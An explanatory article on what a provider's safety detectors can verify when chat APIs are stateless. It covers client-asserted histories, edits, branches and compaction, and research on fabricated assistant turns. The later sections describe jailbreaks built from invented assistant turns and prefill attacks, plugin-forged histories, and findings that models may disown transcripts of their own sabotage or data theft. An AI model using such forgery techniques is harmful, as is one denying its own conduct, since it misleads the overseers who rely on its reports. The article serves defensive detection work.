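# What a safety detector can trust when a chat API keeps no memory between requests

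## What does the provider receive when a chat continues, and what can it check?

A chat API lets one company's software send text to another company's language model and get a reply. The provider runs the model, the operator is the business whose app calls it, and the client is the software that sends the requests. A person using the app sees one continuous conversation, but many chat APIs use stateless serving, which means the provider answers each request using only what that request contains. The client keeps the transcript and sends all of it again with every new message.

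Providers and operators run safety detectors on chat traffic. A per-request detector, which can be a classifier, a rule or the model itself, judges risk from one request alone. One request is enough to recognise some risks, such as someone asking how to make a nerve agent. Other risks depend on the whole session, meaning what a person did in one sitting, including the times, retries and discarded messages. For example, a conversation may have run all night, or a person's distress or false belief may have grown with each turn. Whether a detector can recognise such a session depends on what the provider receives and how much of it the provider can check.

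### The fields of a request

*Migrate to the Responses API* gives a two-turn example for Chat Completions, OpenAI's older but still widely supported chat interface. The first request contains two messages, an instruction to be a helpful assistant and a question about the capital of France. The client adds the answer and a new question ("And its population?") to its list, then sends all four messages. It has to resend the earlier messages because OpenAI treats each request as "independent and stateless". Nothing on the server links the second request to the first, so if the client sent only the new question, "its" would have nothing to refer to.

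Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the same default. The example in its *Using the Messages API* shows how many tokens are billed for each request. Tokens are the chunks of text in which providers meter a model's input and output, and each is roughly a word, or three to four characters, by the rule of thumb in the newsletter post *Context Windows Aren't Memory*. The first request, a greeting, uses 12 input tokens. The second uses 30, although its new question is only six words long, because it also includes the greeting and the reply. Google's *Manage application history* likewise tells developers that their application needs to store the exchange.

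Besides the messages, a request carries instructions, tools and settings. The instructions, usually called the system prompt, are the operator's standing directions for how the model should behave. Anthropic puts them in a separate field, while OpenAI puts them in the message list, labelled "developer" or "system". The tools are definitions of functions the model may call, each with a name, a description and a list of parameters. The settings listed in OpenAI's *Create chat completion* include the model, the maximum output length, the sampling randomness and the reasoning effort.

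The history consists of messages, each with a role and some content, which can be text or, in many cases, images, audio or files. The usual roles are "user" for the person, "assistant" for the model and "tool" for whatever a function returned. According to *Why we built the Responses API* (Coffey and Mital, 2025), OpenAI's first interface had no roles: a developer sent a prompt and the model continued it. OpenAI added roles to support chat interfaces when it built Chat Completions, which took a single weekend. A role is therefore a label that the client attaches to text to help the model tell speakers apart, and it doesn't verify who wrote the text.

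A message with the assistant role may not have been written by the model, although the label suggests it was and OpenAI's reference describes it that way. Anthropic states that earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude" and that developers can write their own, as its example does. Claude models newer than the 4.5 generation reject a request that ends with an assistant message, which rules out prefilling, a technique in which the developer writes the start of a reply and the model continues it. The same invented text is still accepted anywhere earlier in the list, because the rule concerns only the message's position.

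The other checks are also about form. Anthropic's *Create a Message* sets a limit of 100,000 messages per request, and the whole has to fit the model's input limit. Consecutive messages with the same role are legal too; Anthropic merges them into a single turn, so the number of turns that the model processes can differ from the number that the client sent. None of this bears on whether the exchange took place. (Reasoning blocks, which hold the model's hidden reasoning in encrypted form, do carry a signature.)

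### Why providers serve chats this way

Stateless serving is older than language models. Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, who edited the current HTTP/1.1 standard, define HTTP, the protocol that carries Web traffic, as stateless. Roy Fielding gives the classic explanation of the reasons in *Representational State Transfer (REST)*, a chapter of his doctoral dissertation. Under REST's stateless constraint, every request must contain all the information the server needs to understand it, and session state stays entirely on the client. The server can then free its resources as soon as it has answered, which lets the service grow. Recovering from failures is also easier, because if a machine fails partway through a conversation, the client can resend the request and any other machine can handle it.

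Engineers still remove sessions from existing systems for the same reasons. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, opened a session with every connection until its July 2026 release candidate removed sessions. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that sessions had made it impractical to spread requests across many servers, which is called load balancing, and that a dropped connection lost the session's state. Google's *Scaling AI agent infrastructure with the MCP stateless updates* adds that the new core scales on ordinary load-balanced infrastructure.

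Another advantage of a stateless API is that the provider can store less data. Some organisations have a zero data retention arrangement with Anthropic. According to the June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Context windows*, the company does not store data under this arrangement after returning the response. That would be hard to combine with keeping the conversation on the server. But a stateless provider may still log requests, even though it doesn't need the logs to answer later ones. OpenAI stores chat completions by default for new accounts, and Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Claude Fable 5.2, its newest widely available model.

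Fielding's chapter also argues that statelessness helps monitoring, because a monitoring system "does not have to look beyond a single request datum" to determine the full nature of the request. The same is true of chat requests, which makes it easier to screen them one at a time. But when the client keeps the state, the chapter notes, the server has less control over consistent behaviour and depends on many versions of client software working correctly. A safety detector therefore depends on the client to send the conversation history correctly. OpenAI and Anthropic both now offer the option of keeping the conversation on the server.

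### How the repetition adds up

The other cost in Fielding's list is repeated data, and in a chat the repetition grows quickly. Suppose that every message, whether from the person or the model, has *m* tokens, and leave the instructions and tools aside. When the person sends message number *k*, the request holds *k* user messages and *k* − 1 replies, which makes (2*k* − 1)*m* tokens. Over *n* requests the provider processes

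*m* × (1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2*n* − 1)) = *n*²*m* tokens,

because the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*².

If each message is 150 tokens long and the person sends forty, the last request contains 79 messages, or 11,850 tokens. Across all forty requests, the provider receives 240,000 tokens, which is twenty times the length of the conversation itself (12,000 tokens, including the final reply).

Real requests are larger because instructions and tool definitions add a fixed amount to each one, and earlier reasoning can add more. Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that on recent Claude models, the reasoning that preceded earlier replies stays in the history by default. If each reply came with 300 tokens of reasoning, the fortieth request would roughly double, to 23,550 tokens.

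Developers noticed early on that they had to resend the conversation with each request. In *Why does the chat completions endpoint not use a session ID?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer had expected the server to remember a conversation under some identifier, and another complained that having to resend, and pay for, the same messages "boggles the mind". OpenAI bills all the earlier tokens in a conversation as input even when the client chains its requests to a response stored on the server.

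The growth stops at the context window, the maximum amount of text, including the reply, that the model can take into account at once. Forum users in that thread had a limit of about 4,000 tokens, which is full after 13 exchanges at 150 tokens a message. Current Claude models have windows of 200,000 or a million tokens, enough for 666 or 3,333 exchanges of that size. A text chat can now run for a very long time before it has to be cut to fit the window, though an operator may trim it sooner to save money.

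In the forty-message chat, the person's third message appears in 38 of the forty requests. A detector that scores each request as a whole therefore has 38 chances to flag that message, with more context each time, which helps if it missed the problem at first. It may also raise 38 alerts about one sentence, so counting flagged requests will greatly overstate how often a person said something alarming.

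The provider can infer a request's position in a conversation from its size only if the client sent a complete and unaltered history. In that case, if messages average 150 tokens, a request of 11,850 tokens would be the fortieth of its conversation.

### What the provider observes and what the client asserts

The provider observes some of the information that arrives with a request, and the client asserts the rest. A session detector would also want information that never arrives.

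| Item | Class | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival time of this request | Observed | The provider's own clock |
| Account key | Observed | The provider issued the key and checks it |
| Network address | Observed | The connection |
| Earlier messages and their order | Asserted | The client's transcript |
| Roles | Asserted | Labels that the client attaches |
| User identifier | Asserted | A string that the operator chooses |
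| Times of earlier messages | Absent | The message format has no field for them |
| Deleted turns | Absent | The client left them out |
| The person's other sessions | Absent | They travel in other requests |

The observed items are reliable, but they are mostly about the operator. Every request to Anthropic carries a secret key in its header, which authenticates an account and belongs to one workspace within it. A valid key proves only that the sender has it. Anthropic can also check the network address. Since November 5, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, an organisation can have Anthropic refuse requests from addresses that are not on its list, which makes a leaked key less useful to a thief. But many apps route their traffic through the operator's own servers, so thousands of people may share one key and a handful of addresses. The provider then knows which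 business is calling but has observed nothing that distinguishes one of that business's users from another.

The provider must rely on the operator to tell users apart. OpenAI's format has an optional field, the safety identifier, for a string of up to 64 characters that uniquely identifies each user. OpenAI recommends that operators hash the person's username or email address, so that the string reveals no personal details. On October 20, 2026, Anthropic launched a similar feature, user profiles, through which an operator states which of its end customers a request is for. An operator could still give one person five identifiers, or everyone the same one, and the provider could not detect this from a single request. Operators do have a motive to identify customers accurately, because Anthropic can then restrict one misbehaving customer instead of the operator's whole organisation. This makes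 the label more believable, but it is still the operator's own claim.

The missing times are the most awkward gap for anyone interested in long sessions, and ordinary code is enough to lose them. When OpenAI returns a completion, the outer layer of the response contains an identifier and a creation time, with the message nested inside. The sample code in OpenAI's migration guide extracts the message, appends it to the list and sends the list back. The next request therefore doesn't include the provider's timestamp for its own reply, and a four-second pause between turns looks the same as a four-day pause.

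A chat history can still contain a few times from other sources. In Anthropic's format, the result of fetching a web page can include the time of retrieval. An operator may write the current date into the instructions, and a person may mention that it is four in the morning. These times can be informative, but they reach the provider through the client, so they are assertions like the others.

Deleted turns leave even less trace. Through Chat Completions, a client can ask for as many as 128 alternative replies to the same input, and the next request leaves out any it doesn't keep. Requests don't show other sessions either. If someone talks to a model for three hours and then opens a new chat, the first request has one user message in it, just as it would for someone who hadn't used the model that day.

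### Evidence about the input and testimony about the person

Suppose a request arrives with 79 messages in which the user becomes steadily more certain that the neighbours are signalling to each other with their porch lights. Each assistant reply goes along with this belief a little further. In the last message, the user asks whether to go over tonight and make them stop.

A detector can confidently judge that an encouraging reply to this request would be a bad one. This holds whether a frightened person wrote every user message, a tester invented the conversation, or the client supplied agreeable assistant replies that the model never wrote. A fabricated history can influence the model only through the words in the request, and the detector has those words too, so it has all the evidence it needs to decide how the model should answer.

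Strictly, the complete evidence is the input that the provider assembles from the request. For example, a client can send an image as a web address, which means the provider has to fetch the image. For some older Claude models, Anthropic removes earlier reasoning blocks before the model runs, and for two of these models it inserts notes about how much of the context window remains. The provider performs all these steps itself, so it can run its detector after them. OpenAI's request format includes a per-request detector as an optional moderation setting that scores or blocks the input and the generated output.

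A detector might also judge from the same 79 messages that the person has been chatting for hours and is getting worse. That is true only if one person wrote all the user messages, in one sitting and in this order, and read the replies shown in the transcript. Nothing important can be missing either, such as an hour in the middle when they talked about dinner and calmed down. The provider observed none of this, so although the request is evidence about the input, it is only the client's unverified claim about the person.

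The history a client sends is still useful evidence. Most clients presumably send an accurate one, if only because a model answers poorly from a garbled transcript, and Anthropic asks developers to return each response unchanged. A provider might reasonably let the model suggest a break based on that history, since little is lost if it is wrong. Banning an account or alerting someone's family would need stronger evidence, and a single request gives the provider hardly any way to tell which clients have altered the history. Even an accurate history can mislead, because a thread that someone has returned to for ten minutes every evening since spring may look like one long session.

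The two judgements are easy to confuse because the same measurement can serve both. A trajectory signal measures how content changes over turns, such as rising distress or growing agreement with a false belief. Computed over the 79 messages, it describes the text accurately, and a model about to continue that text has good reason to take the trend into account, with no further assumptions needed. If the provider reports the same number as an account of how somebody's evening went, it adds all the assumptions about authorship, timing and completeness, which are not visible in the number itself.

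A detector of long or worsening sessions can't avoid the second use. It needs to know how many hours a session has lasted, but the only time the provider observes for a request is when it arrived. To tell whether a person is getting worse, the detector must compare their present state with an earlier one, and the request's record of that earlier state is the client's transcript. The number of messages can make a session look shorter or longer than it was, since a person six hours in can send a request with one message, and a script that ran for a second can send one with 79. In the forty-message chat, the provider observed all forty requests arrive and could time each on its own clock, but the per-request detector has only the fortieth.

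## How do editing, regenerating, branching and shortening change the history?

The fortieth request of that chat contains all forty messages because the person never went back to an earlier point. Chat apps let people ask for a different reply, reword an earlier question or return to a thread they had dropped, and operators' software shortens long histories to save money. These operations are ordinary and well meant, unlike deliberate fabrication, which is a separate problem, but each changes what the provider receives.

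### The conversation tree

A conversation can be pictured as a tree in which each message is attached to the one before it. If the person only adds messages to the end, the tree is a single line. If they ask for a second reply to the same message, both replies are attached to that message. If they reword an old message, both versions are attached to the same earlier reply, and each has its own continuation. The app sends the model only the active path, which is the line of messages from the start of the conversation to the newest message. *ChatGraPhT* (2025) describes a series of experimental branching interfaces in which the model likewise gets only the history from the root to the new prompt.

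*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed logs that people had sent in, including ChatGPT export files, which store each conversation as a tree. Regenerating a reply adds a sibling next to it, editing and resending an earlier turn starts a new branch, and tool calls can add further messages. Before the researchers could analyse a tree, they had to reduce it to one line, which they did by following parents back to the root from the message marked as current, or from the deepest message if none was marked. They also left out messages flagged as hidden, which are typically system, tool and context messages that the user never sees but that can influence the reply. The abandoned branches remain in the export, where another researcher could examine them, but they are missing from an API request.

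*Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025), which applies ideas from software version control to chats, defines a conversation state as an ordered sequence of messages. It defines a branch as the state saved at a checkpoint, ⟨m1, …, mk⟩, followed by the branch's own messages, ⟨mk+1, …, mn⟩. The model therefore receives ⟨m1, …, mn⟩, which has the same form as a conversation that never branched.

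### What each operation does to the message list

Suppose a person has sent three messages (u1, u2 and u3) and received three replies (a1, a2 and a3). The next request depends on what the person or the software does now.

| Operation | What happens | Next request |
|---|---|---|
| Append | The person sends a fourth message | u1, a1, u2, a2, u3, a3, u4 |
| Regenerate | The person asks for another reply to u3 | u1, a1, u2, a2, u3 |
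| Edit | The person rewords u2 | u1, a1, u2′ |
| Branch | The person starts a second thread from a1 | u1, a1, v2 |
| Cut | The person sends u4 and the app keeps the last three messages | u3, a3, u4 |
| Compact | The person sends u4 and a summary *s* replaces the first four messages | *s*, u3, a3, u4 |
| Import | The client starts a new chat with messages from an old one | x1, y1, x2, y2, u1 |

Appending, regenerating, editing and branching are everyday features that people use knowingly. A regeneration request contains the same messages as the request before it, so a detector that sees only one request can't tell whether it is the first attempt or the fifth. The person's next request includes only the reply they kept, so if they regenerated until the model agreed with them, that reply looks like the model's first.

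How far back people can edit depends on the app. According to *Mutable Transcripts* (Barry and Hines, 2026), Gemini and Duck.ai allow changes only to the latest user message, whereas ChatGPT and Claude allow an edit at any point and start a new branch there. Editing and branching both remove everything after the fork from the request. The person can usually switch back to the old branch, and the next request then follows that one. Keeping the conversation on the server doesn't prevent any of this. With OpenAI's stored responses, a client can branch by naming an older response to continue from.

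Barry and Hines also built a prototype that lets people change earlier messages in a conversation. A person describes a change in plain language, such as turning a question about GDP in 2021 into one about 2022, and a model rewrites all the affected messages, including the assistant's replies. In three sample tasks, this cut the average transcript from eight turns to four. After a rewrite, the next request can contain exchanges that never took place in that form, even though nobody meant to deceive anyone. The 17 people who tried the prototype, most of them technology professionals, preferred it to ordinary chat.

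A person may import an old chat into a new app, or an operator may move its customers to another company's model mid-conversation. In both cases, the old replies keep the assistant role even though a different model wrote them. A person can also paste a whole old chat into the message box, where it counts as one user message even if it covers months of conversation.

The operator's code usually does the cutting and compacting. The person may never find out, because an app can display the whole conversation while sending only part of it. One of TanStack's software libraries for developers drops the oldest messages by default and leaves a short marker in their place. In its example, the limit is 100,000 tokens and the library keeps the most recent 40,000. The marker shows that something is missing, but an operator that writes its own code doesn't have to leave one.

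Other tools remove material but leave the user's messages intact. Inspect, an evaluation toolkit from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can clear the model's reasoning from older turns and then the results of old tool calls, keeping the three most recent tool uses by default. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a similar service on the provider's side. Losing this material matters less to a detector than losing user messages, but clearing an old web page from the history also removes the time it was retrieved.

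Operators' code can also insert system reminders into a conversation or change the available tools partway through, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*. Anthropic accepts that changing earlier context has legitimate uses, although some of its newer models check for such changes when the history includes reasoning blocks.

### A five-hour example

Suppose someone opens a chat at 20:00 and stops at 01:00. They send 40 messages, then go back and reword message 21, which starts a new branch. They send 20 messages on that branch, counting the reworded one. They also ask for 10 regenerated replies. This makes 60 user messages and 70 requests, because each regeneration is a request without a new message.

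| Request | User messages sent so far | User messages in the request | Replies in the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message 40, before the edit | 40 | 40 | 39 |
| Reworded message 21 | 41 | 21 | 20 |
| Last message on the new branch | 60 | 40 | 39 |
| The same request, cut to 19 messages | 60 | 10 | 9 |

The last full request has 79 messages, as many as if the person had sent 40 messages and never gone back. By then the model has written 69 replies, but the request leaves out 30 of them, 20 from the abandoned branch and 10 that the person rejected by regenerating. It also leaves out 20 user messages.

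The order is also misleading. In the last request, the reworded message 21 comes directly after the reply to message 20, although the person sent 20 other messages in between. If they spent two hours on the abandoned branch, the list doesn't show that gap.

The abandoned messages may also have been the important ones. Suppose the person wrote in message 33, before the edit, that they hadn't slept for two days. A detector had at least eight chances to flag that sentence, in the requests for messages 33 to 40. After the edit, no request on the new branch includes it, so a detector judging only the last request can't detect that the person wrote it.

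If the app keeps only the last 19 messages, the detector receives 10 user messages and 9 replies, starting with the thirty-first user message on the active path. The edit had already removed messages from the middle of the session, and this shortening also removes the start. Those 10 user messages are a sixth of what the person sent, so a count based on this request would make the session look far shorter than it was.

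### How compaction works

Cutting throws the old messages away, which can leave the model unable to follow references to them. Compaction replaces them with a summary instead. When the client does this itself, the process has four steps:

1. The client counts tokens until the conversation passes a threshold. In a client-side helper that Anthropic has since deprecated, the default was 100,000 tokens of input and output together.
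2. The client sends the conversation to a model and asks for a summary. It can use a different model from the one in the chat.
3. The client removes the old messages from its list and puts the summary there as a message of its own.
4. The next request contains the summary, any recent messages that the client kept word for word, and the person's new message.

The provider then receives the summary as ordinary text with a role label. The operator chooses the instructions for writing the summary, the model that writes it and how much of the original to keep. Anthropic calls client-side compaction the most likely reason that integrations will have to change to work with its new checks, which suggests that many operators shorten histories this way.

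Providers can also write the summary. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes the older of the company's two methods, which works inside an ordinary request. When the input exceeds a set threshold (150,000 tokens by default, 50,000 at minimum), the API generates a summary and puts it in a "compaction block" at the start of the reply. The model then answers from the summary. The client adds the whole reply to its message list as usual, and on later requests the API drops everything before the block.

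With this method, the request and the model's input can differ widely, because the client may still be sending hundreds of old messages that the model no longer reads. A detector that runs on the assembled input gets the summary, which it needs to judge the next reply. A detector that runs on the raw request also gets the old messages, which contain more information about the session. A provider that wants to judge both the reply and the session would have to check the assembled input and the raw request.

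The newer method, which Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends wherever it is available, separates the summary from the reply. The client sends a compaction request, and the API returns only a signed compaction block. The client then puts this block at the start of its list in place of the messages it summarises, so later requests no longer contain those messages. The client can keep the latest turns word for word, or continue the conversation while the summary is being written. According to AWS's *Compaction*, which covers the Claude models that Amazon hosts, the server keeps no state between these requests and rejects altered blocks.

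When a conversation crosses the threshold, OpenAI's server returns an encrypted item instead of a readable summary. The item carries forward "key prior state and reasoning", and the client may drop most of what came before it. OpenAI describes the item as opaque and not meant for people to interpret. An operator that runs its own detector would therefore find an unreadable string in place of the early part of the conversation. OpenAI can presumably decrypt the item, but it is unclear whether a text classifier could use the contents.

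A summary is much shorter than the conversation it replaces. In a sample response that AWS uses to explain billing, the model reads 180,000 tokens and writes a summary of 3,500. At 150 tokens a message, that would shorten 1,200 messages to the length of about 23.

What survives depends largely on the instructions. Anthropic's default prompt for the older method calls for whatever would help the model continue the task, including "the state, next steps, learnings etc." It doesn't require the number of messages, their times, the person's exact words or how often they came back to the same worry. The model may mention that the user seemed upset, but it doesn't have to. Operators can replace the prompt entirely. One example in the documentation is an instruction to preserve code snippets, variable names and technical decisions, but an operator of a companionship app could request a record of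 the user's mood instead.

The summary can cover only what the client sent. If the person in the five-hour example had edited message 21 before the app compacted the conversation, the 20 abandoned messages couldn't have appeared in the summary. When a compacted conversation grows long again, the next summary is partly a summary of the previous one, so a detail from before the first summary reaches the detector only if both summaries include it.

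However, the five-hour session wouldn't have triggered Anthropic's automatic compaction. Its last request is the same size as the forty-message chat's, well below the minimum trigger of 50,000 tokens. At 150 tokens a message, a chat reaches the default trigger of 150,000 tokens after about 500 exchanges, or about 250 if each reply comes with 300 tokens of reasoning. Chats with long documents or tool results reach it sooner. In plain text chats, an operator is likely to cut the start of a session much sooner than the provider's compaction would remove it.

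### How often people edit, regenerate and branch

A search found no published rates of editing, regenerating or branching in mainstream chat apps, though some may exist. Such rates would help a provider estimate how many messages are missing from a typical request.

Serving traces, which are records of the requests that a service handled, may lack a field that links requests in the same conversation. In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) released a year of traffic from one platform, with 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users. The key fields they list include times, token counts and an anonymised user ID, but no identifier for the conversation or the preceding request. With only these fields, it is hard to tell a regenerated reply from a new conversation of the same length.

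Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) collected more useful records at Alibaba's cloud service for *KVCache Cache in the Wild*. Each follow-up request has a parent ID that links it to an earlier request. If these links follow the conversation tree, two requests with the same parent would indicate an edit, a branch or a regeneration. The paper is mainly about caching, but it also reports how often conversations continue. In the chatbot traffic, 47% of text requests followed an earlier turn, and the longest session had 232 turns. In traffic from developers' own programs, only 0.08% of requests followed an earlier turn. Much of that traffic consists of automated single-turn tasks, but the figure may also miss some conversations. If a client joins the history together itself and sends no parent ID, a long chat would count as a series of single-turn requests.

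Exported chat histories may be the best source of data on everyday use. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) gathered 138,000 conversations from 300 people who requested their data from OpenAI and donated it. The average conversation had 6.0 turns. If the donated files preserve branches, as the exports in the study of delusional spirals did, researchers could count edits and regenerations directly.

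The closest available measurements come from less typical settings. In a field study for *Conversations in Space* (2026), 24 people using an interface designed for non-linear chat created 79 branches in 165 conversations, or about one for every 15 or 16 messages. The rate is probably lower in ordinary apps, where branches are much less prominent. *Exploring Prompt Engineering Practices in the Enterprise* (2024) found a much higher rate of editing, but in a tool meant for writing and repeatedly editing prompts. In the median session, nine out of ten successive requests reflected a change to the prompt.

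Some revisions happen outside the original conversation. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) studied 275,635 story requests in WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models. They had no log of edits, so they counted a prompt as a revision of the most similar earlier prompt if the two shared enough three-token sequences. By their counts, about two thirds of the story prompts were revisions, and 94.2% of those revised a prompt from a different conversation. People who wanted another version of a story often seem to have put a modified prompt into a new chat, though some of these may be edits that the service logged as new conversations. If the new chat begins with that prompt, the provider receives a request with one user message, however many versions came before it.

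### What each operation removes

The table compares the history in the next request with what happened in the session. It shows the effect of a single operation, but in practice operations accumulate, as in the five-hour example.

| Operation | Message count | Order | Discarded content | Start of the session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Append | Correct | Correct | None | Present |
| Regenerate | User messages correct, replies too few | Correct | The rejected replies | Present |
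| Edit an earlier message | Too low | Hides the gap before the edit | The old wording and everything after it | Present, unless the edit was to the first message |
| Branch | Too low | Hides the gap at the fork | The other branches | Present |
| Cut to a recent window | At most the size of the window | Correct within the window | All older messages | Missing |
| Compact | One summary in place of many messages | Reliable only for the messages kept | Whatever the summary omits | Present only as far as the summary covers it |
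| Import | Too high if the messages come from another session | Old messages appear to lead straight into new ones | Whatever the client didn't import | Hidden behind the start of the imported chat |

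## Can anyone tell from the text alone that a history was fabricated?

An imported chat puts another model's replies under the assistant role, with no intent to deceive. In a fabricated history, the earlier turns never took place as shown. Many fabricated histories are also harmless, so a provider that could spot every invented turn would still have to work out why someone invented it.

### Why developers invent turns

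One common reason to fabricate a history is to teach the model by example. A developer who wants answers in a certain format can write a few sample questions with ideal answers under the assistant role, then put the real question last so that the model continues the pattern. Prefilling the start of a reply is another ordinary technique. LiteLLM is a library that connects software to many providers' models, and its documentation page *Pre-fix Assistant Messages* describes a function for checking which models allow prefilling.

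In a December 2025 post on user wellbeing, Anthropic described a safety test built from real conversations in which people had expressed suicidal thoughts or other mental health struggles. Users had shared them anonymously through a feedback button. Older Claude models had written the earlier replies and sometimes handled the situation badly, and Anthropic asked newer models to continue from the middle. The test is hard because the model reads the old replies as its own and tries to stay consistent with them. Anthropic judged 91% of Claude Opus 4.5's responses appropriate, against 73% for Sonnet 4.5 and 36% for the older Opus 4.1.

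Anthropic ran a similar test for sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately only 10% of the time, compared with 16.5% for Sonnet 4.5 and 37% for Haiku 4.5. These figures are harder to interpret because Anthropic used a broad set of old conversations without selecting those with bad replies, so some may have needed little correction.

A test script sends these requests, but each one contains words that a real person wrote to a different model, perhaps months earlier. A per-request detector that received one would identify it as a person in crisis talking to Claude.

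### Do models go along with invented turns?

People also invent turns to get around a model's safeguards. In March 2025, Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* reported that most of the leading AI systems it tested accepted invented assistant turns as their own. Microsoft proposed two remedies that don't rely on judging authorship from the text. Providers could sign conversation histories with a secret key and check the signature when a history comes back, or keep some of the conversation on their own servers.

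Microsoft added that filters on a model's input and output also help, since they can judge dangerous words whoever wrote them.

Someone other than the operator can alter a history. *When AI Meets the Web* (2025) examined 17 third-party plugins that add chatbots to websites. Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (2026) report in *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* that eight of these plugins send the history without protecting it from changes, and that forged histories made attacks three to eight times as successful. A visitor to such a website can invent turns without the operator's knowledge, and the provider sees only the operator's valid key.

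Some newer models are good at resisting invented turns about plain facts. In *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination*, Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and colleagues (2026) ran 15-turn conversations about facts such as the sum of one and one or the formula for water. After four truthful turns, they replaced the model's latest answer with a false one, and the next prompt attributed the false claim to the model. GPT-5.4 Mini accepted the falsehood in none of the later turns, Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite in 0.1% and GLM-4.5-Air in 2.5%. Gemini was far more likely to accept the falsehood when it appeared in a block that looked like verified reference material, doing so in 68.2% of turns.

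These models are small, and they could already answer correctly. But the larger GPT-5.4 gave the planted answer to one plus one in a shortened test with a two-turn history. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) also found that major open-weight models remain susceptible to text inserted at the start of a reply (*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*).

A conversation about someone's life gives a model much less to check. If the history shows the assistant agreeing that the neighbours' porch lights are a code, the model can reject the idea, but it has no separate record of whether it agreed earlier. A detector of fabricated histories has to notice that somebody planted the claim, which is different from rejecting it.

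### Do models notice turns they did not write?

A stateless model has no memory of its earlier replies to compare with the history, so it can only judge whether it would plausibly have given the replies shown there. Researchers call a model's ability to tell inserted assistant text from its own output "prefill awareness".

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this with trivial preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games, because a model might recognize a harmful reply as inserted from its content. They asked each question in seven wordings and kept only the questions on which the model chose the same option every time. They then inserted text arguing for the other option into the model's reasoning, at the start of its reply, or into the history as a complete earlier turn. Afterwards they asked the model whether anyone had inserted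 any of its earlier text, and allowed only a fixed yes-or-no style of answer.

Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 35% of the insertions into its reasoning but only 9% of the complete invented turns. It never flagged an unaltered conversation. Four of the eight models tested flagged almost nothing. Complete invented turns are the hardest case to detect, and they matter most now because newer Claude models still accept them. Those models don't allow prefilling, which the researchers used for the other two kinds of insertion.

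Opus 4.5's balanced accuracy on earlier turns rose to around 70% when the researchers let it reason before answering or described the signs of inserted text. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of inserted text that the model flags and the share of genuine text that it accepts, so guessing scores 50%. Warning the model at the start of the conversation also raised detection, but in unaltered conversations of this type, the model then backed away from its own earlier answer 12% of the time, up from 1% without the warning.

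In 28% of the trials with an invented earlier turn, Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference without flagging anything. A model that does this may still give a good reply, but its behaviour doesn't alert the provider that the history is false.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues took 198 existing conversations, replaced one assistant turn in each with text from another source, and asked 14 models how likely it was that the turn came from elsewhere. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, reached an AUROC of 0.80, meaning it gave a randomly chosen replaced turn a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen original turn 80% of the time. Three older GPT models scored below 0.50, the level expected by chance.

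With an AUROC of 0.80, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of original turns catches only about a third of the replaced ones, assuming the scores for both follow bell curves of equal width. The last request of the forty-message chat contains 39 replies. If all 39 were original and the errors were independent, checking each reply at that threshold would still flag at least one about 86% of the time.

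The experiment's task was also easier than spotting a wholly invented history, because the models could compare the suspicious turn with neighbouring turns from a different source. That comparison isn't possible if one person or model wrote the entire history.

When the researchers asked the 14 models only to continue the conversations, fewer than 1% of each model's replies mentioned tampering. In one conversation about coping with a Holocaust denier, the researchers had inserted a reply about an unrelated software tool. Claude Sonnet 4 put the probability of tampering at 100% when asked directly, but when asked only to continue, it carried on with the original subject and didn't mention the inserted reply.

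### What the models are reacting to

Models often use superficial clues to detect inserted text. When another model rephrased the text without changing its argument, the odds that Opus 4.5 would flag it rose almost fivefold. The odds rose more than twentyfold for the smaller Haiku 4.5, but Gemini 3 Flash showed no such effect. Showing a model examples of its own replies and having it imitate them made the inserted text harder to detect, so a forger who copies the model's style removes one of the best clues.

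Ordinary software can add false clues. Wang and colleagues found that Inspect, the evaluation toolkit, had attached hidden tags to some messages when it reloaded saved transcripts. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as evidence that it hadn't written the messages, and removing them changed its attribution rate on chat transcripts by 24 percentage points. An operator's code could leave similar traces when it saves and reloads a genuine conversation.

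Accuracy also varies with the subject of the conversation and its outcome. With one wording of the question, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80% on coding transcripts but 52% on everyday chats. GPT-5.2 did better on chats than on code. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a successful bug fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its own and generated a claim to remember the whole thinking process. Opus 4.6 tended to make the opposite mistake, identifying most of its own successful coding work as not its own.

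A history that contains bad behaviour may be easier to flag as fabricated, but the flag is harder to interpret. In transcripts where an AI agent had stolen data or sabotaged research, Opus 4.5 said 88% of the time that the earlier turns weren't its own. The researchers had no genuine examples of Opus 4.5 doing these things, so they couldn't measure how often it would deny misconduct that really was its own. This matters for a detector of worsening conversations, because the provider needs to know if a model really has encouraged someone's delusion for an hour. A model that judges authorship by whether a reply sounds like something it would say may deny having written those replies.

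The wording of the question can also change a model's answer. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, studied replies that someone else had begun and ten open-weight models had continued. When asked whether they had intended these replies, the models answered yes for about a quarter of them. When the researchers asked about tampering instead, several Qwen models denied it almost every time, whether or not it had happened.

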